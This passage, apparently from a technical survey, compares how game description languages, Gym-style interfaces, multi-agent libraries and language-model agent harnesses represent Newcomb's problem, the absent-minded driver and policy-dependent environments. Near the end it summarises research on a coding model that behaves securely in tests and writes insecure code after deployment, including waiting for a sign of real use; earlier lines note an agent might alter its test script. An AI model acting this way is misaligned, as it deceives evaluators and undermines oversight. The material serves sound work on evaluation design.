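Aryal and colleagues describe the original dilemma as a conflict between two principles. Dominance favours an option that does better whatever the closed box holds, while expected-utility maximisation favours the option with the best average result. In the first encoding, both principles favour two-boxing, because the closed box is equally likely to be full whichever option the agent chooses. In the second, the choice determines the contents, so one-boxing has the better result and dominance no longer applies. Lewis, who would take both boxes in the original problem, could take one box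 here without contradicting himself. The two games could therefore fail to distinguish agents that disagree about Newcomb's problem, because those agents could make the same choices in both.

One could defend the second encoding as fair if the predictor is perfect, since Bell and colleagues accept that a problem with such a predictor can be a regular decision process. The scores support this defence. An agent that always makes the same choice gets the same payoff as in the original story, and one that randomises earns the same on average as in Bell and colleagues' version, where the payoffs depend on the policy.

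The second encoding is therefore a fair way to calculate what each policy earns, but it is a poor test of how an agent reasons, because a general game player reads the rules before choosing. Under these rules, the player's choice fills the box, which gives it a reason to one-box that is absent from the original problem. Bell and colleagues also consider their own version more realistic for AI, since a program can randomise its actions while someone who knows its source code predicts the probabilities. They add that some problems of this kind are hard to model as games, because the other agents need not respond rationally.

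GDL similarly cannot express the defining feature of the twin prisoner's dilemma. Its rules can easily give two players simultaneous moves and the right payoffs, but they cannot require the same program to play both roles.

### Language models that write the rules

Researchers can ask a language model to write a game as a program and let a search algorithm choose the moves. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in English and records of five games played with random moves. The model wrote a *code world model*, a Python program that computes the legal moves, the next state, the scores and what each player observes. These functions serve much the same purpose as GDL-II's keywords. None of them takes a player's policy as input, so a model writing Newcomb's problem in this format would have to choose between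 the same two unsatisfactory encodings.

Lehrach and colleagues tested the code against the recorded games and sent any errors back to the model for correction. They then used the code for Monte Carlo tree search, which compares moves by simulating how the game might continue. The search ran 1,000 simulations per move. For games with hidden information, the model also wrote a function that estimates the hidden part of the state from a player's observations.

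The researchers tested this system on ten games, four of which they had invented so that the model could not have seen them in training. In nine of the ten, it beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro when Gemini chose moves directly. In the five games without hidden information, it beat Gemini every time and played about as well as the same search given the correct rules. Newer models may play better without search.

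A system can win at gin rummy without correct rules. Even after 500 calls to the model, the code predicted fewer than 80% of the test transitions correctly, but the system still did at least as well as Gemini. Lehrach and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's very weak direct play, citing how often it forfeited.

Smaller models can learn to write such programs too. Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a set of 30 games. They checked its programs in four ways:

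- whether the code compiles and has all the required functions
- whether it survives 100 random games without crashing or breaking basic rules, such as that an unfinished game must have a legal move
- whether it agrees with about five sample games that a larger model wrote from the rules
- whether, in games with hidden information, its guesses about the past fit what the player has observed.

Training on example programs made the code syntactically correct more often, and reinforcement learning on the results of the checks made it follow the rules better. Games with hidden information remained difficult.

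However, tests on sample games can miss an important mistake. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied a small board game with a tiebreak rule that decides only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A code world model without this rule could pass every test on random games, and it was right about more than 98% of the states the search visited. But an agent that planned without the rule won only 40.4% of its games against an opponent with the correct rules, while an agent with the rule won 49.5%.

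If a random game triggers a rule with probability *r*, the probability that *N* random games all fail to trigger it is (1 − *r*)*ᴺ*. Aguilar Martín multiplies this by the loss from playing without the rule to get the expected harm. For the tiebreak rule, the probability is 88% with five random games and 8% with 100. But when the written rules left out the tiebreak, the GPT-5.4 models that Aguilar Martín tested never worked it out, even with more examples or with examples chosen to show it. They seemed to be translating the rules they were given rather than inferring new ones.

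Mistakes about what players can see are even easier to miss, because a record of states and moves does not include what each player observed. In a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden information, Aguilar Martín did not give the model the rule for what is hidden. The model's code predicted every transition correctly but gave players the right observations only 2% of the time.

Direct tests of the guesses about hidden states can also miss faults. Aguilar Martín built a small game, Beacon, and a faulty function for guessing its hidden state. The function passed all 8,156 checks on random games, yet an agent that used it lost every match. When a competent player's game replaced one of the 2,000 random games, the function failed four of 8,190 checks.

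## Step-by-step interfaces such as Gym

A step-by-step interface specifies only how other programs call an environment. The programmer writes the environment's rules in ordinary code, not in the logic used by planning and game description languages. OpenAI Gym made this approach popular, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the interface of its successor, Gymnasium, as the standard for single-agent environments.

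### How an episode runs and ends

With Gymnasium, a tester runs an episode like this:

```
observation, info = env.reset()
terminated = truncated = False
while not (terminated or truncated):
    action = agent.act(observation)
    observation, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
```

`info` is a dictionary for any extra data. The programmer also declares an *action space* and an *observation space*, which define the valid actions and the form of the observations. The action space for Newcomb's problem contains two actions.

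Towers and colleagues relate these functions to a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an observation may reveal only part of the state. `reset` draws a starting state and returns an observation of it. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, `step` draws the next state *s′* from a distribution T(*s*, *a*). It returns an observation drawn from O(*s′*) and the reward R(*s*, *a*, *s′*). Neither function has to return the full state, so the contents of the closed box can stay hidden from the agent.

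The original Gym marked the end of an episode with a single flag, `done`, which Gymnasium replaced with two. `terminated` means that the episode ended because of the state it reached, such as a win or a crash, and `truncated` means that time ran out.

The difference between termination and a time limit matters to many learning algorithms. These algorithms estimate V(*s*), the total reward still to come from state *s*. After each step with reward *r* and next state *s′*, they move this estimate towards *r* if the episode has terminated and towards *r* + V(*s′*) if it has not. (Most also discount V(*s′*) a little.) In CartPole, for example, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 for each step that the pole stays up. Suppose the time limit stops an episode while the pole is upright and V(*s′*) is 50. Without discounting, the correct target is 51. An algorithm given only `done`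 might treat the time limit as a fall and use a target of 1, and so learn to undervalue states in which the pole is well balanced.

### Why Gym left out the agent

Brockman and colleagues left the agent unspecified with two styles of agent in mind. Some agents receive the observation and reward at every step and learn immediately. Others receive only the observation, while separate code collects the rewards and updates the agent later. A standard agent class would have suited one style better than the other. The example code in the Gym paper contains an object called `agent`, but only for demonstration.

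RL-Glue, which predates Gym, had users supply three separate programs for the agent, the environment and the experiment. These could be written in any language that supports network sockets (Tanner and White, 2009). The experiment program set the number of runs and what to measure, and it typically averaged results over many runs, each starting with an untrained agent. Early documentation specifies one agent and one environment at a time.

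Gym's choice not to standardize the agent's interface made agents easier to write, but it left environments with no standard way to run an agent, even one that a programmer passes in. An environment that runs a copy of the agent needs a convention for calling it, like the one in RL-Glue.

OpenAI built Gym to compare learning algorithms, and Brockman and colleagues wanted users to report how quickly an agent learns as well as its final performance. One measure of learning speed is the number of episodes an agent needs before its average reward passes a threshold. Newcomb's problem is usually a single choice by someone who has heard the rules, but an agent in Gym may start with no information about what its actions do and face the same boxes thousands of times.

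### What `step` receives

The body of a Gym environment can be any Python code. *ABIDES-Gym* (2021), which puts a simulated financial market behind the interface, points out that Gym places no constraints on the algorithm that produces the transitions. It might seem, then, that Gym can represent Newcomb's problem in full. Here is an attempt:

```
class Newcomb:
    last_choice = "one box"

    def reset(self):
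        self.closed = 10 if self.last_choice == "one box" else 0
        return "a clear box with 5 in it, and a closed box", {}

    def step(self, action):
        reward = self.closed + (5 if action == "two boxes" else 0)
        self.last_choice = action
        return "", reward, True, False, {}
```

This environment fills the closed box before the agent acts, based on a prediction that the agent will repeat its choice from the previous episode. The prediction works well for many agents. If an agent one-boxes with a fixed probability *p*, then from the second episode on, the closed box is full with probability *p* and the agent earns 5 + 5*p* on average, the same as in Bell and colleagues' version.

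However, an agent can beat this predictor by changing its behaviour. Suppose the agent knows there are ten episodes. The table compares the agent's total reward with what it would earn if the predictor knew its current policy.

| What the agent does | Predictor uses the last choice | Predictor knows the policy |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxes ten times | 100 | 100 |
| One-boxes nine times, then two-boxes | 105 | 95 |
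| Two-boxes ten times | 60 | 50 |

The best policy in the first column takes both boxes at the end. The predictor has no record of the agent doing this, so it fills the box and the agent collects 15. In the second column, the predictor foresees the switch, and the agent gets only 5. The class above turns Newcomb's problem into one about reputation, in which the agent benefits from one-boxing because it fills the next box.

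A more sophisticated predictor could look for patterns in the agent's past choices, but it would still have only those choices to work from, because `step` receives an action and nothing about how the agent chose it. The environment also cannot tell apart the two agents that always press the left button, since it only ever receives "left" from both.

Giving `step` more arguments does not necessarily reveal more about how an agent makes decisions. In *Jaxnasium* (2026), a library for fast training, `step` takes the environment's state and a random key (a number that determines the chance events) as well as the action. A tester can therefore return to an earlier state and see what a different action would have led to. But this restores only the environment, not the agent, so it does not show whether the agent would ever have taken that action.

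Programmers can get around the limit in two ways. They can bypass the interface, since nothing in Gymnasium prevents Python code from importing the agent's files or searching the computer's memory for the agent. They can also put more information into the action. Gymnasium accepts actions made of several parts, so an agent can submit its probability of one-boxing along with its choice, much as in Aryal and colleagues' environment. It also accepts text, so an action could even be a program. In both cases, the submission doesn't show how the agent decided on it, so the test harness has to make sure that the agent really uses the submitted policy.

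### Code compared with logical rules

GDL describes only discrete games, whereas Gymnasium's built-in environments include robots with continuous joint movements and simulated contact forces. But a program can reason about GDL rules in ways that are difficult or impossible with arbitrary Python.

A general game player can work out the legal moves, the possible outcomes and the information sets before it moves. An agent in Gym normally doesn't receive the environment's code, so it has to discover the rules by acting. Even if it had the code, it couldn't answer every question about the environment mechanically, because no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop.

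Rules also help testers, because GDL's syntax guarantees that the predictor's legal moves cannot depend on the agent's simultaneous move. With the Python class, someone has to read the code to confirm that the class fills the box before the agent acts. This is easy in a class this small, but much harder in a simulator with thousands of lines.

The better form depends on what the tester wants to measure. To test whether an agent can reason from a description of Newcomb's problem, the tester has to tell it how the predictor works. A Gym environment can do this only through an observation, such as a paragraph of English, and nothing checks that the paragraph matches the code.

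### Several players

In 2016, Gym's designers listed support for games with several agents as future work. *Unified Distributed Environment* (2022) noted that this support was still pending. Other libraries provided it instead.

PettingZoo extends the ideas of Gymnasium to many agents. In its main interface the agents take turns:

```
env.reset()
for player in env.agent_iter():
    observation, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.last()
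    if terminated or truncated: action = None
    else: action = policies[player].act(observation)
    env.step(action)
```

`agent_iter` gives the next player to move, and `last` returns what that player needs to know, including the reward it has earned since its previous turn. PettingZoo also has a parallel interface for games in which everyone moves at once. Its `step` takes a dictionary with one action for each player and returns separate dictionaries of observations, rewards and other information.

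OpenSpiel, a library of games from DeepMind, follows the game tree more closely. The program holds an explicit state, reads from it whose turn it is and which moves are legal, and then applies a move. OpenSpiel treats chance as a player with known probabilities, as GDL-II does, whereas a PettingZoo environment usually draws random numbers internally. OpenSpiel can also describe what a player knows at a given point, which identifies the player's information set. If the game is small enough, an algorithm can therefore calculate expected scores exactly by going through the whole tree. It can also copy a state and try several continuations, although, as with *Jaxnasium*, the copy does not include the players.

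Either library can run the twin prisoner's dilemma if the tester assigns the same agent to both players:

```
policies = {"first": agent, "second": agent}
```

This line belongs to the harness. As in GDL, nothing in the game itself makes the players twins.

### Environments for language-model agents

As of late 2026, many tests of language models involve longer tasks, such as repairing a program or finding information on the web. The model acts through *tool calls*, which are structured requests for actions such as running a command or opening a file. It usually works in a *container*, an isolated set of files and programs that the tester can recreate for each attempt. A *grader* then computes the score.

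Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025) announced OpenEnv, a standard for such environments that the company developed with Meta. OpenEnv is the current standard closest to Gym. Each environment runs in a container and receives requests over a network. According to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv*, its main functions are `reset`, `step` and `state`, and it can offer tools to a model through MCP, the Model Context Protocol. The project is still experimental.

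According to the standard text on OpenEnv servers, an episode is over when an observation contains `done: true`, so these servers use one flag where Gymnasium has two. According to the same text, users can call `state` at any time to inspect the environment. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that could make this call would be able to see inside the closed box if the programmer had stored the box's contents in the state.

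Other tools start from the task. Harbor, a framework from the developers of the Terminal-Bench benchmark, keeps each task in a folder:

```
repair-parser/
    instruction.md             what the agent has to do
    task.toml                  time limits and other settings
    environment/Dockerfile     how to build the container
    tests/test.sh              how to grade the result
```

Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, builds a test from a dataset of problems, a *solver* and a *scorer*. The solver can be a single call to a model or an agent with tools. The verifiers library, from the company Prime Intellect, similarly combines a dataset, code that runs the interaction, and a *rubric* of functions that compute the reward.

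Much of the old interface remains under other names. Building a fresh container replaces `reset`, a tool's output is an observation, and the grader's score is a reward, although it is often given only once, at the end. OpenEnv still has `step`, but the method matters less in a task like the one above, where the agent may run hundreds of commands before the test script checks the files that remain. Two agents that leave the same files get the same score even if they took different actions, so such a grader receives even less information than a PDDL validator, which checks each action in the plan.

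Some graders read the full transcript, which may include reasoning the model wrote before acting. This is more than `step` receives, but it still records only one attempt. It does not give the probabilities of other choices or show what the model would have done in situations that did not arise. These tests can also go beyond the old interface in two ways. An environment can call the model under test through its API, which comes close to running a copy of the agent, and an agent with enough access to its container may be able to alter the test script.

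### The harness and the score on ARC-AGI-3

An agent's score depends on the setup as well as the environment. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which an agent has to find out what its actions do and what the goal is. It is scored on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% on an adapted setup and 49.8% on the standard one.

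ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, explains the two setups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers an earlier model. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward notes it selects, but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness preserves that reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize cannot read. When a conversation grows too long, this harness also uses *compaction*, which replaces older material with a shorter version.

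ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The lowest score with the adapter was 34 points above the highest score without it. Reasoning effort made a great difference on the Standard harness and almost none with the adapter, perhaps because a model that keeps its earlier conclusions doesn't have to work them out again. The adapter was also cheaper at every effort level, and at maximum effort the run cost about $17,000 instead of $26,000.

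OpenAI had found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The official harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI changed both settings at once, and ARC Prize's adapter also combines them, so the published scores do not show how much each contributes.

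OpenAI recommends that testers use the same settings as its own products. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defended its official scores by arguing that leaving out provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize has since decided to publish labelled results from both harnesses. The Standard harness is useful for comparing models under identical conditions, but a low score on it is weak evidence that a model cannot work out unfamiliar rules. GPT-6 Astra could evidently work out the rules of nearly all these games once it could keep its reasoning.

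In the two-function description of the loop, the environment μ is the same program in both setups. The harness is part of the agent π, because it decides how much of the history reaches the model and passes the model's choice back to the environment. GPT-6.2 Astra with and without the adapter are therefore two different agents, and their scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ by about 30 points. A tester who found such a gap between two models in Newcomb's problem would need to rule out the harness as the cause before concluding that the models reason differently about prediction.

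Other harnesses add abilities as well as memory. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a setup that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what it observed. ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together, since the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

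Frieder's (2026) competition entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used files as long-term memory. Its agents recorded confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and could consult them after the original conversation had left the model's context. The system ran an open-weight model on a single graphics card without internet access and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes this score to many design and training choices rather than to any one component.

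## What a representation assumes about memory and time

The two harnesses compared on ARC-AGI-3 differ in how much information a model keeps from one move to the next. Forgetting usually makes a good decision harder to find, but it can also change which decision is best. The standard example is a driver who can't remember how many exits he has passed.

### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. He has to leave the highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both, he has to spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he cannot tell whether he has already passed the other.

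If he always exits, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. Neither rule takes him home, because home requires a different action at each exit. But he can randomise. If he continues with probability *p* at every exit, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*². His average payoff is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The slope, 4 − 6*p*, is zero at *p* = 2/3, where the payoff is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit would earn 1.25.

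The driver lacks *perfect recall*, the property of never forgetting one's own earlier moves and observations. His is an extreme case that Piccione and Rubinstein call *absentmindedness*, in which two points on the same path belong to the same information set. They prove that randomising at each decision can beat every fixed rule only in problems with absentmindedness. A player who forgets an earlier observation but always knows which decision he is facing gains nothing by randomising.

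### Whether to revise the plan at an exit

When the driver reaches an exit, he learns nothing new, since he knew he would reach one. Yet his calculation seems to change. If he made the trip many times with *p* = 2/3, he would reach the first exit every time and the second on two trips in three, so three-fifths of the exits he met would be first exits. He therefore gives probability 0.6 to being at the first. If he now picks a new *p* for this exit and any later one, he expects

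0.6(4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4(4 − 3*p*).

This is highest at *p* = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping to the plan. But a driver who used *p* = 1/3 from the start would average only 1.

Aumann, Hart and Perry argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no paradox, because the driver controls only the exit in front of him. If he takes it as given that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, exiting now earns 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing earns 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6, so he has no reason to change the plan.

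In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein ask why a driver should think that changing his mind now is no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances. If he assumes instead that any rule he adopts now will also govern later exits, the only rule he never wants to revise is to exit with probability 5/9, which gives an average payoff of 32/27, or about 1.19. They find both assumptions plausible and neither universally valid, although they accept that the driver ought to commit to the original plan.

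They also turn the dispute into a test for a program. At each exit, the program works out its rule and is then offered a replacement rule that continues with some other fixed probability from then on. If the program uses the best plan and the replacement continues with probability 1/3, following the calculation above would lead it to accept at the first exit and average 1 instead of 4/3.

The driver's problem can therefore distinguish agents that reason differently. However, the averages of 1.33 and 1.19 are so close that a tester would need many hundreds of trips to tell them apart. The tester would need far fewer trips by counting how often each agent exits, which is a third of the time for one and five-ninths for the other.

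### Where each formalism puts memory

As a Gym environment, the problem takes a few lines:

```
class Driver:
    def reset(self):
        self.passed = 0
        return "an exit", {}

    def step(self, action):
        if action == "exit":
            return "", 4 * self.passed, True, False, {}
        self.passed += 1
        if self.passed == 2:
            return "", 1, True, False, {}
        return "an exit", 0, False, False, {}
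```

This class does not make the agent forget. An agent can earn 4 on every trip if it counts its own moves, or if it receives the whole history, which is longer at the second exit. The agent faces the driver's problem only if the harness passes it just the latest observation and it keeps no notes. The difficulty cannot arise in PDDL, because a plan is an ordered list of actions and "continue, exit" solves the problem.

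Game theorists represent forgetting by how they draw a game's information sets, but the definition of a game behind Thielscher's universality theorem rules this out. For each stage of the game, the definition gives each player an *information partition*, which groups the points that the player cannot tell apart at that stage. Every path through the tree must meet each partition exactly once. The driver's two exits would have to share an information set, and so a partition, which the path to the motel would meet twice. The driver's problem is therefore not a game in Thielscher's sense, and the theorem does not cover it.

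Schiffel and Thielscher instead treat memory as a property of the player, not the game. GDL-II rules specify what each player perceives, but whether the player remembers it depends on the player's design. The information sets derived from the rules show what a player with perfect memory could know, and such a player can always distinguish two sequences of different lengths. The game master sends the turn number and the player's own last move with every request, so a driver in a GDL-II match could lose track of his position only by ignoring these messages.

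The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed a version that does fit Thielscher's definition. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, he held that an information set should never contain two decisions on one path, and he replaced the driver with two agents, each equally likely to face the first exit. If both use the same rule, the equilibrium is again to exit with probability 1/3. But if one always exits and the other always continues, their average payoff is 2, more than a single driver can achieve. Entering the same program in both roles would not prevent this in GDL-II, because the game master sends each player its role, and the program could exit in one role and continue in the other.

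OpenSpiel lets a tester choose between the two kinds of player. Its *information state* contains everything a player has seen and done, while its *observation* may contain only what the player can see now. In poker, for instance, an observation might show the player's cards and the size of the pot but leave out the order of the bets. An agent that receives only observations and doesn't store them may therefore lack the perfect recall that a game's information states assume.

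### Models that restart or run in parallel

A language model called through an API normally has only its training and the current request to work from. If the harness sends the same prompt at both exits, the model, like the driver, cannot tell which exit it has reached. The same is true of an agent that crashes after the first exit and restarts from its original instructions. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, point out that problems like the driver's are rare for people but can arise for AI agents because someone can copy them or erase their memory.

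Parallel copies of an agent create the same structure. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) describes one agent running several times in the same environment, where one copy does not know what another has just learned. If a theorist puts the copies' moves in some order and hides earlier moves from later copies, identical copies with identical prompts all decide at the same information set, one after another on a single path through the game tree.

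*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives the practical example of a recommendation system that runs on many phones, which can't communicate with each other for a day. Its designers want to learn what users like. Under a deterministic rule, every phone would show the same content and the designers would learn little, so each phone should choose at random.

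Small details of the setup, such as a timestamp in the prompt or a saved note that reads "passed one exit", can remove the problem by showing the model where it is. If the harness always takes the model's most likely answer, a model with identical prompts at both exits acts the same way at both and can earn only 0 or 1, however well it reasons about the problem. A tester could instead ask the model for a probability and draw the action from it.

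Safety tests can also have the structure of the driver's problem. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) consider a coding model that prefers to write insecure code once deployed. The company deploys it only if it writes secure code in every test, and the model cannot tell tests from real use. With one test and one real task, misbehaving in the test corresponds to taking the first exit, misbehaving only in real use to taking the second, and behaving well throughout to reaching the motel. If behaving well in real use is worth a quarter as much to the model as misbehaving there, their formula gives a 1/3 probability of misbehaving, the same as the driver's probability of exiting.

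In a larger worked example, there are 1,000 tests and 10,000 real tasks, and the model gets no payoff from behaving well. Its best policy is to write insecure code on about one in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it writes insecure code on about ten of the real tasks.

These figures hold only if the model never recognises a test. If real use often contains an unmistakable sign that it is real, the model's best strategy may be to behave well until it sees that sign, and no number of tests would reveal this strategy.

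Absentmindedness also makes it harder to work out the best possible score. The driver's payoff is a quadratic in *p* because he may decide twice. With more decisions at one information set, the payoff becomes a polynomial of higher degree. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding its maximum is NP-hard, so probably no fast method works in every case. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a commercial solver that guarantees the best answer finished on 27.9% of 61 test problems within the time limit, usually four hours. Faster methods found policies that no small change would improve, but such policies can be far from the best.

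### Environments that do not wait

A watch would help the driver if he knew how long it takes to reach the first exit. Most of the formalisms above don't track time while the agent decides. PDDL2.1 can specify how long an action takes, but the planner finishes its search before the plan begins. In Gym, the loop waits at `agent.act` until the agent returns an action, so an agent can spend an hour on a move in CartPole without the pole falling any further. The usual time limit counts steps instead of seconds.

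GDL matches do have a clock. When a player is late, the game master makes a random move for it and tells it the move in the next message. Schiffel and Thielscher call this information vital, since the player would otherwise not know its own history. In a game with only the moves `one_box` and `two_box`, an agent that was always late would one-box about half the time, whatever it would have decided.

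Even with this clock, the state of the game doesn't change until the players submit their moves. Some simulations likewise have a calendar that advances only when the agent acts. *ARE* (2025) gives the example of VendingBench, where the environment reports new customer purchases in a batch each simulated morning.

In an *asynchronous* environment, the world changes while the agent is still deciding. A programmer can build one from an ordinary loop by measuring how long the agent takes and then moving the world forward by the same amount:

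```
started = clock()
action = agent.act(observation)
env.advance(clock() - started)
observation, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
```

Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) use a similar method in *Gaia2*, which tests language models on a simulated phone with email, messages and a calendar. In one task, the model has to message some colleagues and order a cab if nobody replies within three minutes. Froger and colleagues ran the time-sensitive tasks twice, once with the clock running while the model wrote and once with writing time set to zero. Without the delay, Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate rose from 8.1% to 26.7%, and GPT-5's, at high reasoning effort, rose from 0% to 34.4%. With the clock running, more reasoning made GPT-5 worse at these tasks. Its score fell from 5.2% at minimal effort to 2.3% at low effort and 0% at high effort, while its average over all task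 types rose from 18.2% to 42.1%.

Newer models face the same conflict. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six types of video game, including Snake and Tetris. In all six, the last command stays in force until the next one arrives. When the games paused for each decision, GPT-6.1-sol beat Jev, a smaller and faster kind of model that picks from a list of options, in five of the six. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds to reply, and Jev took about half a second.

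The fastest model in the comparison averaged only 7.42, so speed alone was not enough. Pan and colleagues raised Jev's average to 24.19 by having GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures and write instructions for it. GPT-6.1-sol did this between games, so its reasoning took up no playing time.

When the clock measures seconds, a score also depends on the computer that runs the model and on how busy it is. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) avoids this by advancing the world according to the number of tokens the model writes. The score is then the same on any hardware, but a model gains nothing from producing tokens faster, although speed would help it in real use.

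An asynchronous environment can distinguish between two agents that always make the same choices but at different speeds. It is still an ordinary environment if each moment without a new command counts as a decision to continue.

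## Environments that depend on the agent's policy

A company that makes self-driving cars could test whether careful driving works better than aggressive driving by having each car pick one of the two styles at random every morning. Other drivers couldn't tell which style a car had picked, so they would treat all the cars alike, and the careful days might well go better. But if the company then made every car careful every day, other drivers would learn that these cars always give way and would start to cut them off. The trial would miss this effect because it measures the benefit of a single careful day, not the harm from a reputation for being careful. Bell and colleagues, who give this example, cite reports of drivers bullying timid autonomous cars.

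In an ordinary environment, other drivers could learn the car's reputation only from its past actions. A policy-dependent environment uses the probabilities of the car's actions directly, as if the other drivers already knew them.

### Newcomblike decision processes

Bell and colleagues call their formal version a *Newcomblike decision process*. Unlike in a Markov decision process, the transition and reward functions also take the agent's policy π as an input, so T(*s*, *a*) becomes T(*s*, *a*, π) and R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) becomes R(*s*, *a*, *s′*, π). Since a policy covers every state, these functions can depend on what the agent would choose in states it never reaches.

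For Newcomb's problem, this adds one argument to Gym's `step`:

```
class PolicyNewcomb:
    def step(self, action, policy):
        closed = 10 if random() < policy["one box"] else 0
        reward = closed + (5 if action == "two boxes" else 0)
        return "", reward, True, False, {}
```

Here `random()` draws a number between 0 and 1. If the agent one-boxes with probability *p*, one-boxing yields 10*p* on average and two-boxing yields 5 + 10*p*. Averaging these over the agent's choices gives the 5 + 5*p* found earlier.

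| *p* | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | The policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Two-boxing gives 5 more than one-boxing in every row, but the best policy is never to two-box. No agent can get the 15 in the last row, because an agent with *p* = 1 never takes both boxes.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* describes such predictors with a *dependence function*, which maps the agent's policy to the predictor's policy. In the code above, this function returns *p* unchanged, but for a less accurate predictor it could return a value closer to 0.5.

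Robert Nozick, who first published Newcomb's problem, used a harsher rule: the predictor leaves the closed box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, finds this restriction unmotivated, and notes that Aaronson proposed in 2013 that the box be filled with probability *p*. The rule matters a great deal to an agent that learns by experiment. Under Nozick's rule, an agent that one-boxes 99% of the time and otherwise experiments with two-boxing would never find the closed box full, and would learn that one-boxing pays nothing. Bell and colleagues mostly study *continuous* processes, in which a small change of policy has only a small effect. They consider this realistic because an environment that estimates the agent's probabilities from samples responds to them smoothly.

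### Death in Damascus

In another of their examples, Death is coming for a man in Damascus, who can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already chosen the city where he expects to find the man, and the man survives only if he is in the other one. Survival is worth 10. If the man stays with probability *p* and Death knows this, staying pays 10(1 − *p*) and fleeing pays 10*p*, so the policy earns

*p* × 10(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*) × 10*p* = 20*p*(1 − *p*).

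Always staying and always fleeing both earn 0. Tossing a fair coin earns 5, more than any other policy. In a Markov decision process, by contrast, at least one optimal policy never randomises.

Bell and colleagues also use an asymmetric version, in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. If the man flees with probability *f*, he earns 20*f* − 15*f*², which is five times the absent-minded driver's payoff and is also highest at 2/3. In both problems the same probability governs two choices, the driver's at two exits and the man's and Death's in Damascus.

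### Ratifiable policies

A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if, given that the agent follows it, no action has a higher average reward than the ones it takes. One-boxing fails this test because an agent with *p* = 1 would earn more by taking both boxes. The fair coin in Damascus passes because staying and fleeing then both have an average reward of 5. Bell and colleagues take the term from a philosophical doctrine, still disputed, that is roughly that a decision is rational only if the acts it selects are best given that decision.

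Every continuous Newcomblike process has at least one strongly ratifiable policy, but it need not be good. The table includes two games in which the other player draws its move from the agent's policy. In the Coordination Game, the agent gets 2 if both players choose A, 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. In Loss-Averse Rock-Paper-Scissors, the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss.

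| Problem | Strongly ratifiable policies | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Always two-box (5) | Always one-box (10) |
| Death in Damascus | Even mix (5) | Even mix (5) |
| Asymmetric Death in Damascus | Flee with probability 2/3 (6.67) | The same (6.67) |
| Coordination Game | Always A (2), always B (1), or A with probability 1/3 (0.67) | Always A (2) |
| Loss-Averse Rock-Paper-Scissors | Even mix (−3) | Always the same move (0) |

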